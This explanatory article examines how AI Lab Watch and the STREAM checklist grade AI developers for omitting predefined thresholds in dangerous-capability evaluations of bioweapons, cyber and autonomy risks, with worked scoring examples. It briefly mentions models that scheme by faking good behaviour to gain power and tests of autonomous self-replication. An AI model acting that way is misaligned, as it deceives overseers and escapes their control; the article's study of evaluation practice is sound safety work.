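# How AI lab scorecards and indices graded missing evaluation thresholds

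## What a predefined evaluation threshold is and how its absence can be graded

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run dangerous capability evaluations, which test new models for abilities that could enable severe harm. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, companies mostly check whether a model can help people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research by itself. The cheapest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a team can run within days. In a far more expensive kind, novices attempt a laboratory task, some with the model's help and some with only ordinary online resources, and evaluators compare how many in each group succeed.

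Developers report the results in a system card (also called a model card or model report), a document published with the model that describes its testing and safeguards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observed that companies cite these results to support important claims about risk, with little consistency in the details they provide.

A system card covers a particular model, while a safety framework is the developer's standing policy behind it. The framework sets out which severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model becomes capable enough to pose them. Most developers wrote theirs voluntarily, though some laws now require one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for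 Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that frameworks typically have an "if-then" structure: if a model reaches a certain ability, the developer must show that its safeguards are good enough before going further.

The "if" half is the capability threshold, which describes, usually in words, an ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for each kind of risk, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. High calls for safeguards before release, and Critical calls for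 them during development too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives a similar industry consensus threshold, which a model reaches if it significantly enables non-experts to create biological threats, compared with other resources. None of these descriptions includes a test score. OpenAI's wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

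### Two places where a threshold can be missing

A predefined threshold is a test result, fixed before testing, that would justify a conclusion about whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon. A rule-out criterion is a threshold for concluding that the model lacks the ability, and a rule-in criterion is one for concluding that it has it. Some developers also use an alert threshold, a test result below the capability threshold that triggers closer examination.

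McCaslin and colleagues explain the intuition behind ruling out a capability. If a model does badly on a very easy test of a skill, evaluators can reasonably infer that it is weak at that skill overall. They ask evaluators to set the threshold before running the test, to promote impartiality. They do not expect any single test to settle the question.

The first place a threshold can be missing is the framework, which may not define one that anyone could measure. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Most of the nine describe their thresholds in words, and METR singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. In principle, a developer could derive its threshold from a risk tolerance, the level of risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and severity of harm. Nuclear engineers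 can do this because they have historical failure rates. Estimates of risk from AI are more qualitative, and any numbers often come from consulting experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

The second place a threshold can be missing is the individual test. A company may report a score in a system card without saying what score would have counted as safe. This can happen even when the company's framework is precise, and a company with a purely qualitative framework can still publish a rule-out criterion beside each test.

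A lab can announce a verdict without stating the score that would decide it. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The announcement repeated the capability threshold, which includes developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. But it gave no test scores and did not say what result would have let OpenAI rule the capability out, so readers could not check how close the call was. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, so its earlier caution looks sound.

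### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives its model a 100-question test on troubleshooting biology experiments. The model gets 62% right, while human experts average 55%. In the system card, the developer concludes that the model cannot guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work.

If the developer stated no criterion, the result shows that the model did about as well as an expert on this test, and perhaps better. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 9.5 points either way, so even the lead over the experts is uncertain. The conclusion about novices does not follow. The developer can say that answering questions is much easier than working at a bench, which is true, but it could have said the same if the model had scored 80%. A critic can say that expert-level advice is what a novice lacks, and nothing in the system card settles who is right.

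Now suppose the developer had written down, before testing, that a score below 40% would rule the ability out. The model's 62% is clearly above that threshold, even allowing for the margin of error. The test therefore doesn't support the claim of safety, and the developer needs other evidence or stronger safeguards. But the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous. That would require a separate criterion for ruling the ability in, which a developer might reasonably decline to set for a question-and-answer test.

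Finally, suppose the developer saw the 62% and then announced that anything below 70% is safe. The model passes, but it would have passed with almost any score, because the developer could have set the threshold above it.

| What the developer stated | Model scores 35% | Model scores 62% | Model scores 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | Open to argument | Open to argument | Open to argument |
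| "Below 40%", before testing | Rules the ability out | Does not rule it out | Does not rule it out |
| A line drawn after seeing the score | "Safe" (line at 40%) | "Safe" (line at 70%) | "Safe" (line at 90%) |

Suppose a dangerous model would score below 40% one time in twenty, and a harmless model twelve times in twenty. If the developer fixes the threshold at 40% in advance, a score below it divides the odds that the model is dangerous by twelve. If the developer sets the threshold after seeing the score, dangerous and harmless models both pass every time. A pass then leaves the odds unchanged, though a biologist may still learn something from the raw score of 62%.

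Readers therefore need some way to know that the developer set the threshold before testing. In a sample answer that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers to copy, the company registers its threshold with an outside party before it runs the test. The threshold is 60%, the score of human novices. A lower score is strong evidence against the dangerous ability, and a higher score is minor evidence for it that calls for more testing. For plans that must stay private, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) mentions that the developer can publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the document. Anyone who later sees the document can use the hash to check that it has not changed.

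### Why weak testing undermines a rule-out criterion

A rule-out criterion relies on a low score, but a model can score low because the evaluators tested it badly. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability during testing, for instance by giving it tools, allowing several attempts or removing its training to refuse. Suppose the model in the example had no tools and a clumsy prompt, and scored 35%. It would have met the "below 40%" criterion, even though the same underlying ability produces 62% under better conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, call such results false negatives. They add the condition that success on the test must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If another route to the weapon does not need troubleshooting skill, a low score proves little, however well the evaluators ran the test.

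A model's reported score can be far below what it gets with better elicitation or more attempts. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) gives examples that he describes as cherry-picked. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

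The usual remedy is a safety buffer, where the threshold is set well below the level that would cause concern. The Frontier Model Forum suggests human expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk in biology, and advises leaving room for elicitation techniques to improve after release. The 40% threshold in the example leaves a buffer of 15 points below the expert average, but a buffer of that size would not have covered the gap in Meta's tests. A stated criterion is therefore only as reliable as the account of elicitation that comes with it. Rule-in criteria do not have this weakness, since poor elicitation cannot make a model look more capable than it is.

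### The case against fixing numbers, and the reply

Developers have serious reasons to hesitate before setting thresholds in advance. Tests saturate when the best models score near full marks, and then no longer distinguish between those models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that one set of biology tests was saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out, as Stein-Perlman noted. Scores are also a poor guide to real harm. A benchmark doesn't measure whether an attacker could get hazardous materials or a specialised facility, a limitation that the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. The Forum also warns that evaluators often discover flaws in a test's design only while running it, so registering a plan in advance may sometimes be undesirable. Microsoft says in its framework, which METR quotes, that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while understanding of the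 risks is still developing.

Anthropic (2026) describes the problem as a "zone of ambiguity" in its explanation of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

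Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, accepts that turning a capability threshold into a score is hard. But he says a developer that can't do it can still state a lower bound, a score at which it will reassess the model's abilities and risks. It can also state an upper bound as a conservative commitment. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, also accept that developers may have justifiable reasons to prefer holistic judgment. They ask companies to publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, and to revise it as they learn more. They note that OpenAI already uses "indicative thresholds" internally.

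The reply seems right as far as it goes. A zone of ambiguity is the range between a rule-out line and a rule-in line, and its existence is a reason to publish two numbers, or only the lower one, rather than none. Anthropic has in practice acted on the lower edge. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution because, in a passage that Ho and Berg quote in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, it had determined that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". (ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for that stricter level of protection.)

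But a lower bound is useful only while some models fall below it. After that, the developer needs another way to argue that its models are safe. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* distinguishes between showing that a system lacks dangerous abilities and showing that it is safe even if it has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had by then all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. The case for the safety of such models depends on their safeguards, so a biology rule-out criterion matters less. It still matters for weaker models, and for any model that a company claims is below a higher threshold.

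### What a rater has to decide

Four outside efforts have graded developers on their thresholds: AI Lab Watch, the STREAM checklist, SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Each needed a rubric, meaning written criteria and a scale for turning evidence into a score, and had to settle which documents to read. A rater who grades frameworks will notice that a developer has no measurable threshold but may miss that its system cards omit rule-out criteria, while a rater who grades system cards may miss the gap in the framework. Raters also have to decide how far to search. McCaslin and colleagues count only what a single model report contains, so that readers can find the evidence in one place, and give no credit for a criterion in a separate blog post.

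Then the rater must choose between points and expert judgment. Points are easier for outsiders to check. STREAM awards 1, 0.5 or 0 for each item, but it measures only the quality of reporting, so a report can comply even if its risk assessment is badly flawed. In the worked example, a developer could declare any score below 95% safe, add a short justification, and get credit for having a threshold. An expert could mark that down as absurd, though another expert might set the limit differently. Reed and colleagues still found some subjectivity unavoidable when they applied STREAM. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors met to resolve differences, and a few disagreements went to a majority vote.

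Developers that say nothing about their thresholds are the hardest to grade. Reed and colleagues picked three of the more detailed reports and left out companies that had published none or too little. That suits a study of good practice, but a ranking on the same basis would let the most secretive companies escape a grade. Giving a zero for undisclosed criteria avoids this, but it treats a developer that keeps its criteria private like one that has none. McCaslin and colleagues make an exception for details that would be hazardous to publish. The developer keeps its credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party vouches for them in the report.

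## AI Lab Watch: one researcher's scorecard and his review of evaluation reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who collected the examples of weak elicitation at Meta and Google DeepMind, gave companies percentage scores on his public scorecard, AI Lab Watch. The scorecard covers everything from security to long-term planning, so a missing threshold can affect only part of a company's score. He also wrote a review of the evaluations in companies' system cards, which gives no grades but addresses missing thresholds directly.

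### The first scorecard

Stein-Perlman launched the scorecard on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he wrote that he had collected actions developers could take to improve safety and then evaluated some leading developers against them. The project had no funding or organisation behind it. He worked alone, except that friends gave advice and one of them did most of the web development.

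His original goal involved getting public attention, but some weeks before the launch he realised he was not on track to get it. He thought a project built for attention would need a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts as scorers, and criteria more people could agree on. He expected someone else to start such a project soon. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which later drew on his tracker of companies' safety research, fits much of that description.

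The scorecard relied on public information, which made security hard to grade from the start. One commenter, Dan H, argued that Google protects its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has much more experience. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but replied that it was hard to capture how good a company's security is with objective criteria and public evidence. Thresholds raise the same difficulty because a company may keep them in internal documents.

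Microsoft scored 1% for risk assessment. A critic found that surprising, because Microsoft had signed voluntary commitments at the White House to check its models for the relevant hazards. But a promise to look for hazards is weak evidence that a company has looked, and outsiders can't tell from it what the company would have counted as a bad result. A low score therefore seems fair, though 1% is too low to distinguish a company that has made the promise from one that has not.

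Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic gave Stein-Perlman corrections. He said the company's policy mentioned only evaluations during training because of a drafting error, and that Anthropic also repeated evaluations every three months after release. He also described a new internal policy for reporting breaches of the company's safety rules. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48, partly because it had answered him. No other company had sent him substantive corrections at that point.

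### From a described danger to a test score

Stein-Perlman's *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (September 2024) recommends that developers write a capability threshold for each way a model might cause severe harm, then "operationalize it as an eval score". He suggests lower and upper bounds as a fallback for developers who cannot do this. The advice applies to developers who argue that their model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. He says the score should include a safety buffer, which allows for weak elicitation and can also give the developer some months of warning before a model reaches the real threshold.

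Stein-Perlman did not expect companies to run an expensive test on every weak model. If a model is far from having a dangerous ability, its developer can use a strictly easier version of the test, because any model that would reach the threshold on the full version would also reach it on the easier one. The developer can also use a different, cheaper test if it sets the threshold low enough, which depends on how well scores on the cheaper test predict scores on the expensive one. Suppose a developer finds that every model scoring below 30% on a cheap quiz also scores below 5% on a realistic planning task. It can then run the planning task only for models that reach 30% on the quiz. If the two scores are only loosely related, it needs a lower threshold, perhaps 15%.

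No leading developer met this standard at the time. Stein-Perlman wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all doing poorly at setting capability thresholds. Google DeepMind scored its models from 0 to 4 on most of its tests but had no predetermined thresholds. On some tests, even a perfect result would have been well below 4. In its framework, Google DeepMind promised "early warning evaluations", each with a specific condition for passing. Its researchers had tentatively proposed such a condition for a model's ability to copy itself and spread, but the framework did not include it. OpenAI described its risk levels in words but did not translate them into results on particular tests.

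Anthropic did have a numerical threshold, but Stein-Perlman misread it. The company tested models for autonomous replication, meaning the ability to survive and spread without human help. Its policy referred to a model that could pass half of these tests, where a pass meant succeeding in at least 10% of attempts. In a comment under his post, Stein-Perlman took this as the point at which Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards, and he complained that the company's test report treated it as only an early warning. In October he withdrew the complaint, writing that the policy was ambiguous and did not really commit Anthropic to what he had thought. Even a careful reader can misread a threshold unless the policy states both the score and what must happen when a model reaches it.

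In the same post he ranked the companies on their evaluations. He put Google DeepMind first and OpenAI second, with Anthropic level with OpenAI or slightly behind. Meta was far behind these three, and every other company was further behind. He endorsed this ranking only weakly, and it didn't take into account the quality of the companies' thresholds.

### What the 2025 scorecard measured

On 26 May 2025 Stein-Perlman announced a replacement for the first scorecard. According to *I made a new safety scorecard*, he had redone the content from scratch, and visitors could click any company, category or cell for details.

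By 13 July 2025 the new scorecard covered seven companies in seven categories. Risk assessment had the largest weight, at 27%. Preventing harm from scheming models, which fake good behaviour to gain power, counted for 21%. The remaining weights were 14% for boosting safety research, 12% each for preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security, 8% for sharing information about risks, and 6% for planning.

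Evaluation thresholds belong under risk assessment. AI Lab Watch describes this category as covering evaluations and uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Their purpose is to "determine whether models have dangerous capabilities or how close they are". A test can hardly do this unless somebody decides which results would indicate a dangerous capability. The category also covers whether companies are preparing to check that their models will behave well in high-stakes situations.

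The overall score is a weighted average. Anthropic scored 44% for risk assessment, and 44% of 27 is 11.9, so the category contributed 11.9 points to its overall score. The other six categories contributed about 15.6 points between them, which brings the total to 27 after rounding. Anthropic therefore lost 15.1 of the points available for risk assessment. The same calculation for all seven companies gives these figures:

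| Company | Risk assessment score | Points earned, out of 27 | Points lost | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 11.9 | 15.1 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | 7.8 | 19.2 | 21% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 8.6 | 18.4 | 17% |
| Meta | 1% | 0.3 | 26.7 | 5% |
| xAI | 1% | 0.3 | 26.7 | 3% |
| Microsoft | 1% | 0.3 | 26.7 | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0.0 | 27.0 | 1% |

OpenAI lost 18.4 points in this category, so it cannot have lost more than that for leaving out thresholds or otherwise failing to say what its results meant. It lost fewer for this unless it did everything else in the category perfectly. Each tenth of the category is worth 2.7 points of the overall score. If explaining results made up a fifth of the category, a company that explained nothing would lose 5.4 points. That is more than the gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and about half the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

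Thresholds made almost no difference for the four companies at the bottom of the table, because they had earned next to nothing for testing their models and there was little to interpret. One advantage of this scoring is that a company could not improve its score by publishing less. But a reader cannot tell from a score of 1% whether a company ran no tests, ran them badly, or ran them and did not publish the results.

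Google DeepMind led Stein-Perlman's ranking of evaluations in September 2024. Ten months later, it was third for risk assessment. The change cannot be attributed to thresholds, because the criteria were different and the companies had released new models and reports in between.

### The review of evaluation reports

Stein-Perlman announced a second website, AISafetyClaims.org, with the new scorecard. There he analysed the companies' evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and he believed this was about the only analysis of its kind. Two months later, in a newsletter issue on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, he called the site mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, his post of 9 June 2025, presented his main findings. In a comment under the post, he wrote that he built the site because the companies were running and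 interpreting their evaluations poorly, and some experts knew this, but nobody had written it up.

His central finding was that companies usually do not explain why their results indicate safety, even when the scores look strong. The clearest case is OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, implying that they could not yet do so. On one of the four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting it reported, o3 did so well that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI did not say how it had concluded that o3 still could not give novices that help, or what result would have changed its mind.

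These scores do not prove that o3 was dangerous, since answering questions is easier than laboratory work. But OpenAI needed to make that argument itself, and without it the published results are, if anything, evidence against the company's conclusion.

Google DeepMind published less about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It said the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts trying to draw out dangerous help, but the only results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman points out that readers could not tell whether the company was arguing that the model was weaker than a human expert or that the model would be safe even if it were stronger.

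Anthropic said it had shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It explained how scores related to dangerous ability for only one of its tests. Another test used part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 corresponds very roughly to a human expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 and the older Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.21, but METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same tasks.

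The scores from the two sets of testers differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between the two models. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a score below 0.4 would rule the ability out, Claude 3.6 Sonnet would have passed when Anthropic ran the test and failed when METR did. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse and allowed that there might be a good reason, but he thought Anthropic should have explained it.

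OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models one attempt at each AI research task. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts and count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once, because a 10% success rate can probably be improved. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each one will pass such a task about 65% of the time. This model would exceed a 50% threshold with ten attempts per task but not with one, so a developer that sets a threshold score also has to set the number of attempts.

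### Thresholds without explanations

Anthropic did mention thresholds for many tests in its next report, on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It had released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, but said Sonnet 4 remained below the thresholds of concern. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests this conclusion depended on. He called the thresholds for an uplift experiment and a set of bioweapons questions absurd. Anthropic also stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

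He also noticed that in the Claude 4 report, Anthropic said only that its models were below the threshold on biology tests it had called saturated a few months before, without mentioning its earlier statement. A checklist that gave a point for stating a threshold would have missed the problem, because a reader had to remember the previous report to see it.

The findings on cyberattacks were more mixed. OpenAI said that its models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level Capture the Flag challenges, exercises in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what share would have been sufficient. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on three simulated networks that it considered key indicators of catastrophic risk. It gave no scores and reported only that Opus 4 generally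 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of the three.

Anthropic better explained its reasoning for another group of hacking challenges. It said that a model without the relevant skills would be unlikely to give experts meaningful help or run an operation by itself, so failure could rule out the danger. However, the passage Stein-Perlman quotes gives no number for the "consistent success" that would matter. He also accepted that Google DeepMind's reported cyber results were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous. But the company had not stated its thresholds, and he thought its elicitation of Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably poor, so better testing might well have shown dangerous abilities.

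### How far the criticism holds

A commenter on the June post defended the high thresholds, arguing that existing tests do not require a model to remember things over long periods or to learn continuously, and that these abilities account for much of the difference between test scores and real usefulness. A developer might then be right to demand an extremely high score before becoming concerned. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a high threshold with a justification, but it does not excuse having no threshold. The same commenter could not see why Anthropic had treated one of its new models as possibly dangerous and the other as safe.

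Another reader asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman had no formal standard for this, and his use of the word "absurd" is an example of the problem. But his main complaint doesn't depend heavily on such a standard, because readers can check whether a company's report includes the result that would change its conclusion without deciding what that result should be.

A company might also have good reasons that it has not published. Stein-Perlman conceded that some of the practices he criticised might be justified, or at least better than they looked from outside. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public documents, but METR still concluded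 that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised both the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of the results. The review covered a different risk and a much later model, so it cannot confirm what Stein-Perlman wrote about biology in 2025, but it does make it harder to assume that companies have the missing reasoning in their files.

Stein-Perlman thought the remedy should be easy. Companies could report their results, explain how they interpreted them and say what would change their minds. Better elicitation and real accountability would be harder. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the post was less hopeful and asked why companies would do any of this, since they tend to report only what benefits them. Stating a threshold takes little staff time, but a company may lose a lot if it then has to delay a release because its model has crossed the line.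 Stein-Perlman does not account for this when he calls the remedy "easy".

Part of the review soon became outdated. By late August, the leading companies were relying on safeguards to argue that their most powerful models were safe. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes these safeguards as filters to block harmful answers and security to stop extremists from stealing the models. The change came too late to show whether o3 had been below OpenAI's threshold, but it meant that Stein-Perlman had to examine a different kind of claim for the strongest models.

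### Percentages from one person

Stein-Perlman chose AI Lab Watch's criteria, weights and scores himself, and said so on the site. He called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and wrote that he endorsed the words more than the numbers. He weighted each item by how important he thought it was for safety and how much the available evidence could reveal about it.

Different category weights would usually produce the same ranking. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20%, OpenAI 15%, Meta and xAI 4% each, Microsoft 3% and DeepSeek 1%. Stein-Perlman could have put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind, though, by raising the weight for risk information from 8% to about 23% and shrinking the others in proportion. The scores within each category also depend on his judgment, and changing the weights cannot correct them.

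Some readers objected to having percentages at all. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, his announcement of the rebuilt version, that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing their value. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped visitors find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

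Another commenter called it silly to give scores based on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman had put a similar question to the companies. He gave Anthropic's risk assessment 44%, but a reader could not tell what score would be good enough. OpenAI, however, used its test results to support the release of a model, while Stein-Perlman did not call any company safe because of its score. His scores are useful for comparing companies and finding the evidence behind each score, but they are too rough to support much argument about a difference of three or four points.

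The written review avoided false precision, but it concentrated on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies that had published enough to criticise. Stein-Perlman acknowledged in July 2025 that he wrote little about xAI and Meta because they did so little on safety that there was less to discuss, and he considered them worse for it. Someone who read only the June review could easily have concluded that the three most forthcoming companies were the worst offenders. The scorecard corrects that impression, since it gave xAI and Meta 1% each for risk assessment.

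No company replied to the June post in the comments on LessWrong or the EA Forum. When xAI published its safety framework later that summer, Stein-Perlman called it "dreadful", and he reported a week later that the company had not replied. The last listed issue of his newsletter is from September 2025, and Reletter showed nothing newer nine months later.

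## STREAM: a checklist that scores each reported test

Stein-Perlman complained that companies did not say what results would change their minds. One of the 28 questions in STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is whether the developer has stated such results. AI Lab Watch gave each company a percentage, but STREAM scores each test separately, since a system card can report one test well and another badly.

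STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Two of its eight authors work at METR, two at SecureBio (a biosecurity group that designs tests for AI models), two at GovAI (a research centre on AI governance) and one at Stanford University. The eighth, McCaslin, is independent. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written to analyse companies' reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors extended it separately, merged their drafts and asked 23 outside experts for comments. Version 1 covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology.

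### How a test earns points

The 28 items fall into six groups. Three items cover the threat the test is relevant to, nine cover how evaluators built and graded the test, three cover elicitation, three cover the model's performance, five cover the human or other baseline, and five cover the interpretation of the results. The interpretation items apply once to the whole system card.

Each item lists minimum details and further details for full credit. A card earns 1 point on an item if it gives all the minimum details and all or most of the further ones, and 0.5 if it gives only the minimum. If any minimum detail is missing, the card normally gets 0 for that item, however much else it includes.

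Three items apply only when people grade the answers and three only when a model does, so none of the six applies to a multiple-choice test. Two more apply only to tests without a human baseline. That leaves 20 items for a multiple-choice test with a human baseline.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a card informative enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every item that applies. They kept the half points to recognise developers that made a good-faith but incomplete effort.

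### The two items that ask for a threshold

STREAM asks for a rule-out criterion in its group of items on threats, not the group on interpretation. Item 1(ii) covers "what evaluation results would 'rule in' or 'rule out' capabilities of concern". A developer gets half a point just for saying whether the test could give compelling evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. To get a full point, the developer must also name a score or range, justify it briefly and say when they chose it.

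Under item 6(ii), in the interpretation group, a developer earns half a point for stating the "'falsification' conditions" for its overall conclusion, meaning the combination of test results or other evidence that would have changed that conclusion. In particular, the developer must say what would have led it to assign a higher risk. It earns the other half point for stating whether it registered these conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

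The sample answer that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for 6(ii) shows why a developer might need both items. An imaginary company lists five conditions and says it would have raised the model's risk level if at least three had held. The conditions include the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, the model improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and testers getting past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. If two of the five conditions held, a reader would know that the model was one condition short of the higher risk level, which a rule-out score for a single benchmark would not show.

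The other four interpretation items require no threshold score. They cover whether the developer connects its conclusions to the evidence, predicts how performance might improve after release, says how long staff had to consider the results, and describes any notable disagreements.

### One test through the checklist

Take the earlier example of the biology troubleshooting test, on which the model scored 62%. Suppose the test is multiple choice, so 20 items apply, and the system card earns full marks on the 18 that do not concern thresholds. Its total then depends on what the developer wrote about the remaining two:

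| What the system card says about thresholds | Item 1(ii) | Item 6(ii) | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| A low score would be strong evidence of safety, but no number | 0.5 | 0 | 18.5 |
| "Below 40%", justified and fixed before testing | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| The same, plus registered conditions for a higher risk level | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| "Below 70%", justified but chosen after testing, plus unregistered conditions for a higher risk level | 1 | 1 | 20 |

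A developer that says nothing about thresholds loses only two points and still scores 90%. A reader who saw only the total would think the test was very well reported, even though the card omits what score would have worried the developer. STREAM's stricter standard, under which every item counts, handles this better because extra detail about the answer key cannot make up for a missing threshold.

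The last row is more troubling. The developer set its threshold after seeing the 62% and still got full marks, because the rubric gives credit for reporting when the threshold was chosen, even if that was after the result. STREAM's fill-in template likewise lets a developer write that it did not register its interpretation. A developer could probably even leave out the timing and keep the full point on 1(ii), which requires only "most" of the additional details. STREAM rewards disclosure here, so a reader has to check what the developer disclosed as well as the score.

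A developer also gets full credit on 1(ii) without naming a threshold if it says that the test plays no significant part in its safety assessment. This exemption is reasonable for a minor test, but a developer could claim it for every test. It would then have trouble with another item, which requires it to state what evidence its conclusion depends on.

### The comparison of three system cards

In October 2025, Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, used it to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had released these reports between April and June, before STREAM existed.

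The tests included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, and ProtocolQA, which also asks about them. Anthropic's report also had a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons. Version 1 of STREAM does not cover uplift studies or red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model, so the graders left them out.

For each item, the graders recorded the passage that supported their judgment and wrote a short rationale. Only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report because of time constraints, but all three authors then reviewed the assessment. They sent each company's safety team a summary of its grades and considered any objections before finalizing the scores.

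To see what was already possible, the graders took the best score that any test in any of the three reports had earned on each item. Of 23 items, at least one report partly or fully met 16, and 8 of those were fully met somewhere. No report met the other seven. The total is 23 rather than 28 apparently because of the alternative items. This composite is much better than any real report, as the figures for single tests show:

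| System card | Test | Items met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test, and a test of weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 on each |

The figures for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the highest scores those models' reports received on any test. The paper may have swapped the denominators for ProtocolQA and LAB-Bench, because under STREAM's rules an open-ended test with a human baseline should have 23 applicable items and a multiple-choice one 20. With either set of totals, OpenAI and Anthropic met about half the items on these tests, and Google DeepMind met about a quarter at best.

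### Scores on thresholds and interpretation

All three reports got zero on item 6(ii) because none gave concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities. For o3, this matches Stein-Perlman's criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The STREAM paper discusses only this one of the five interpretation items in its text and shows the grades for the other four in a chart. McCaslin and colleagues had already credited OpenAI and Anthropic with saying how long they expected their models to stay below the next capability threshold.

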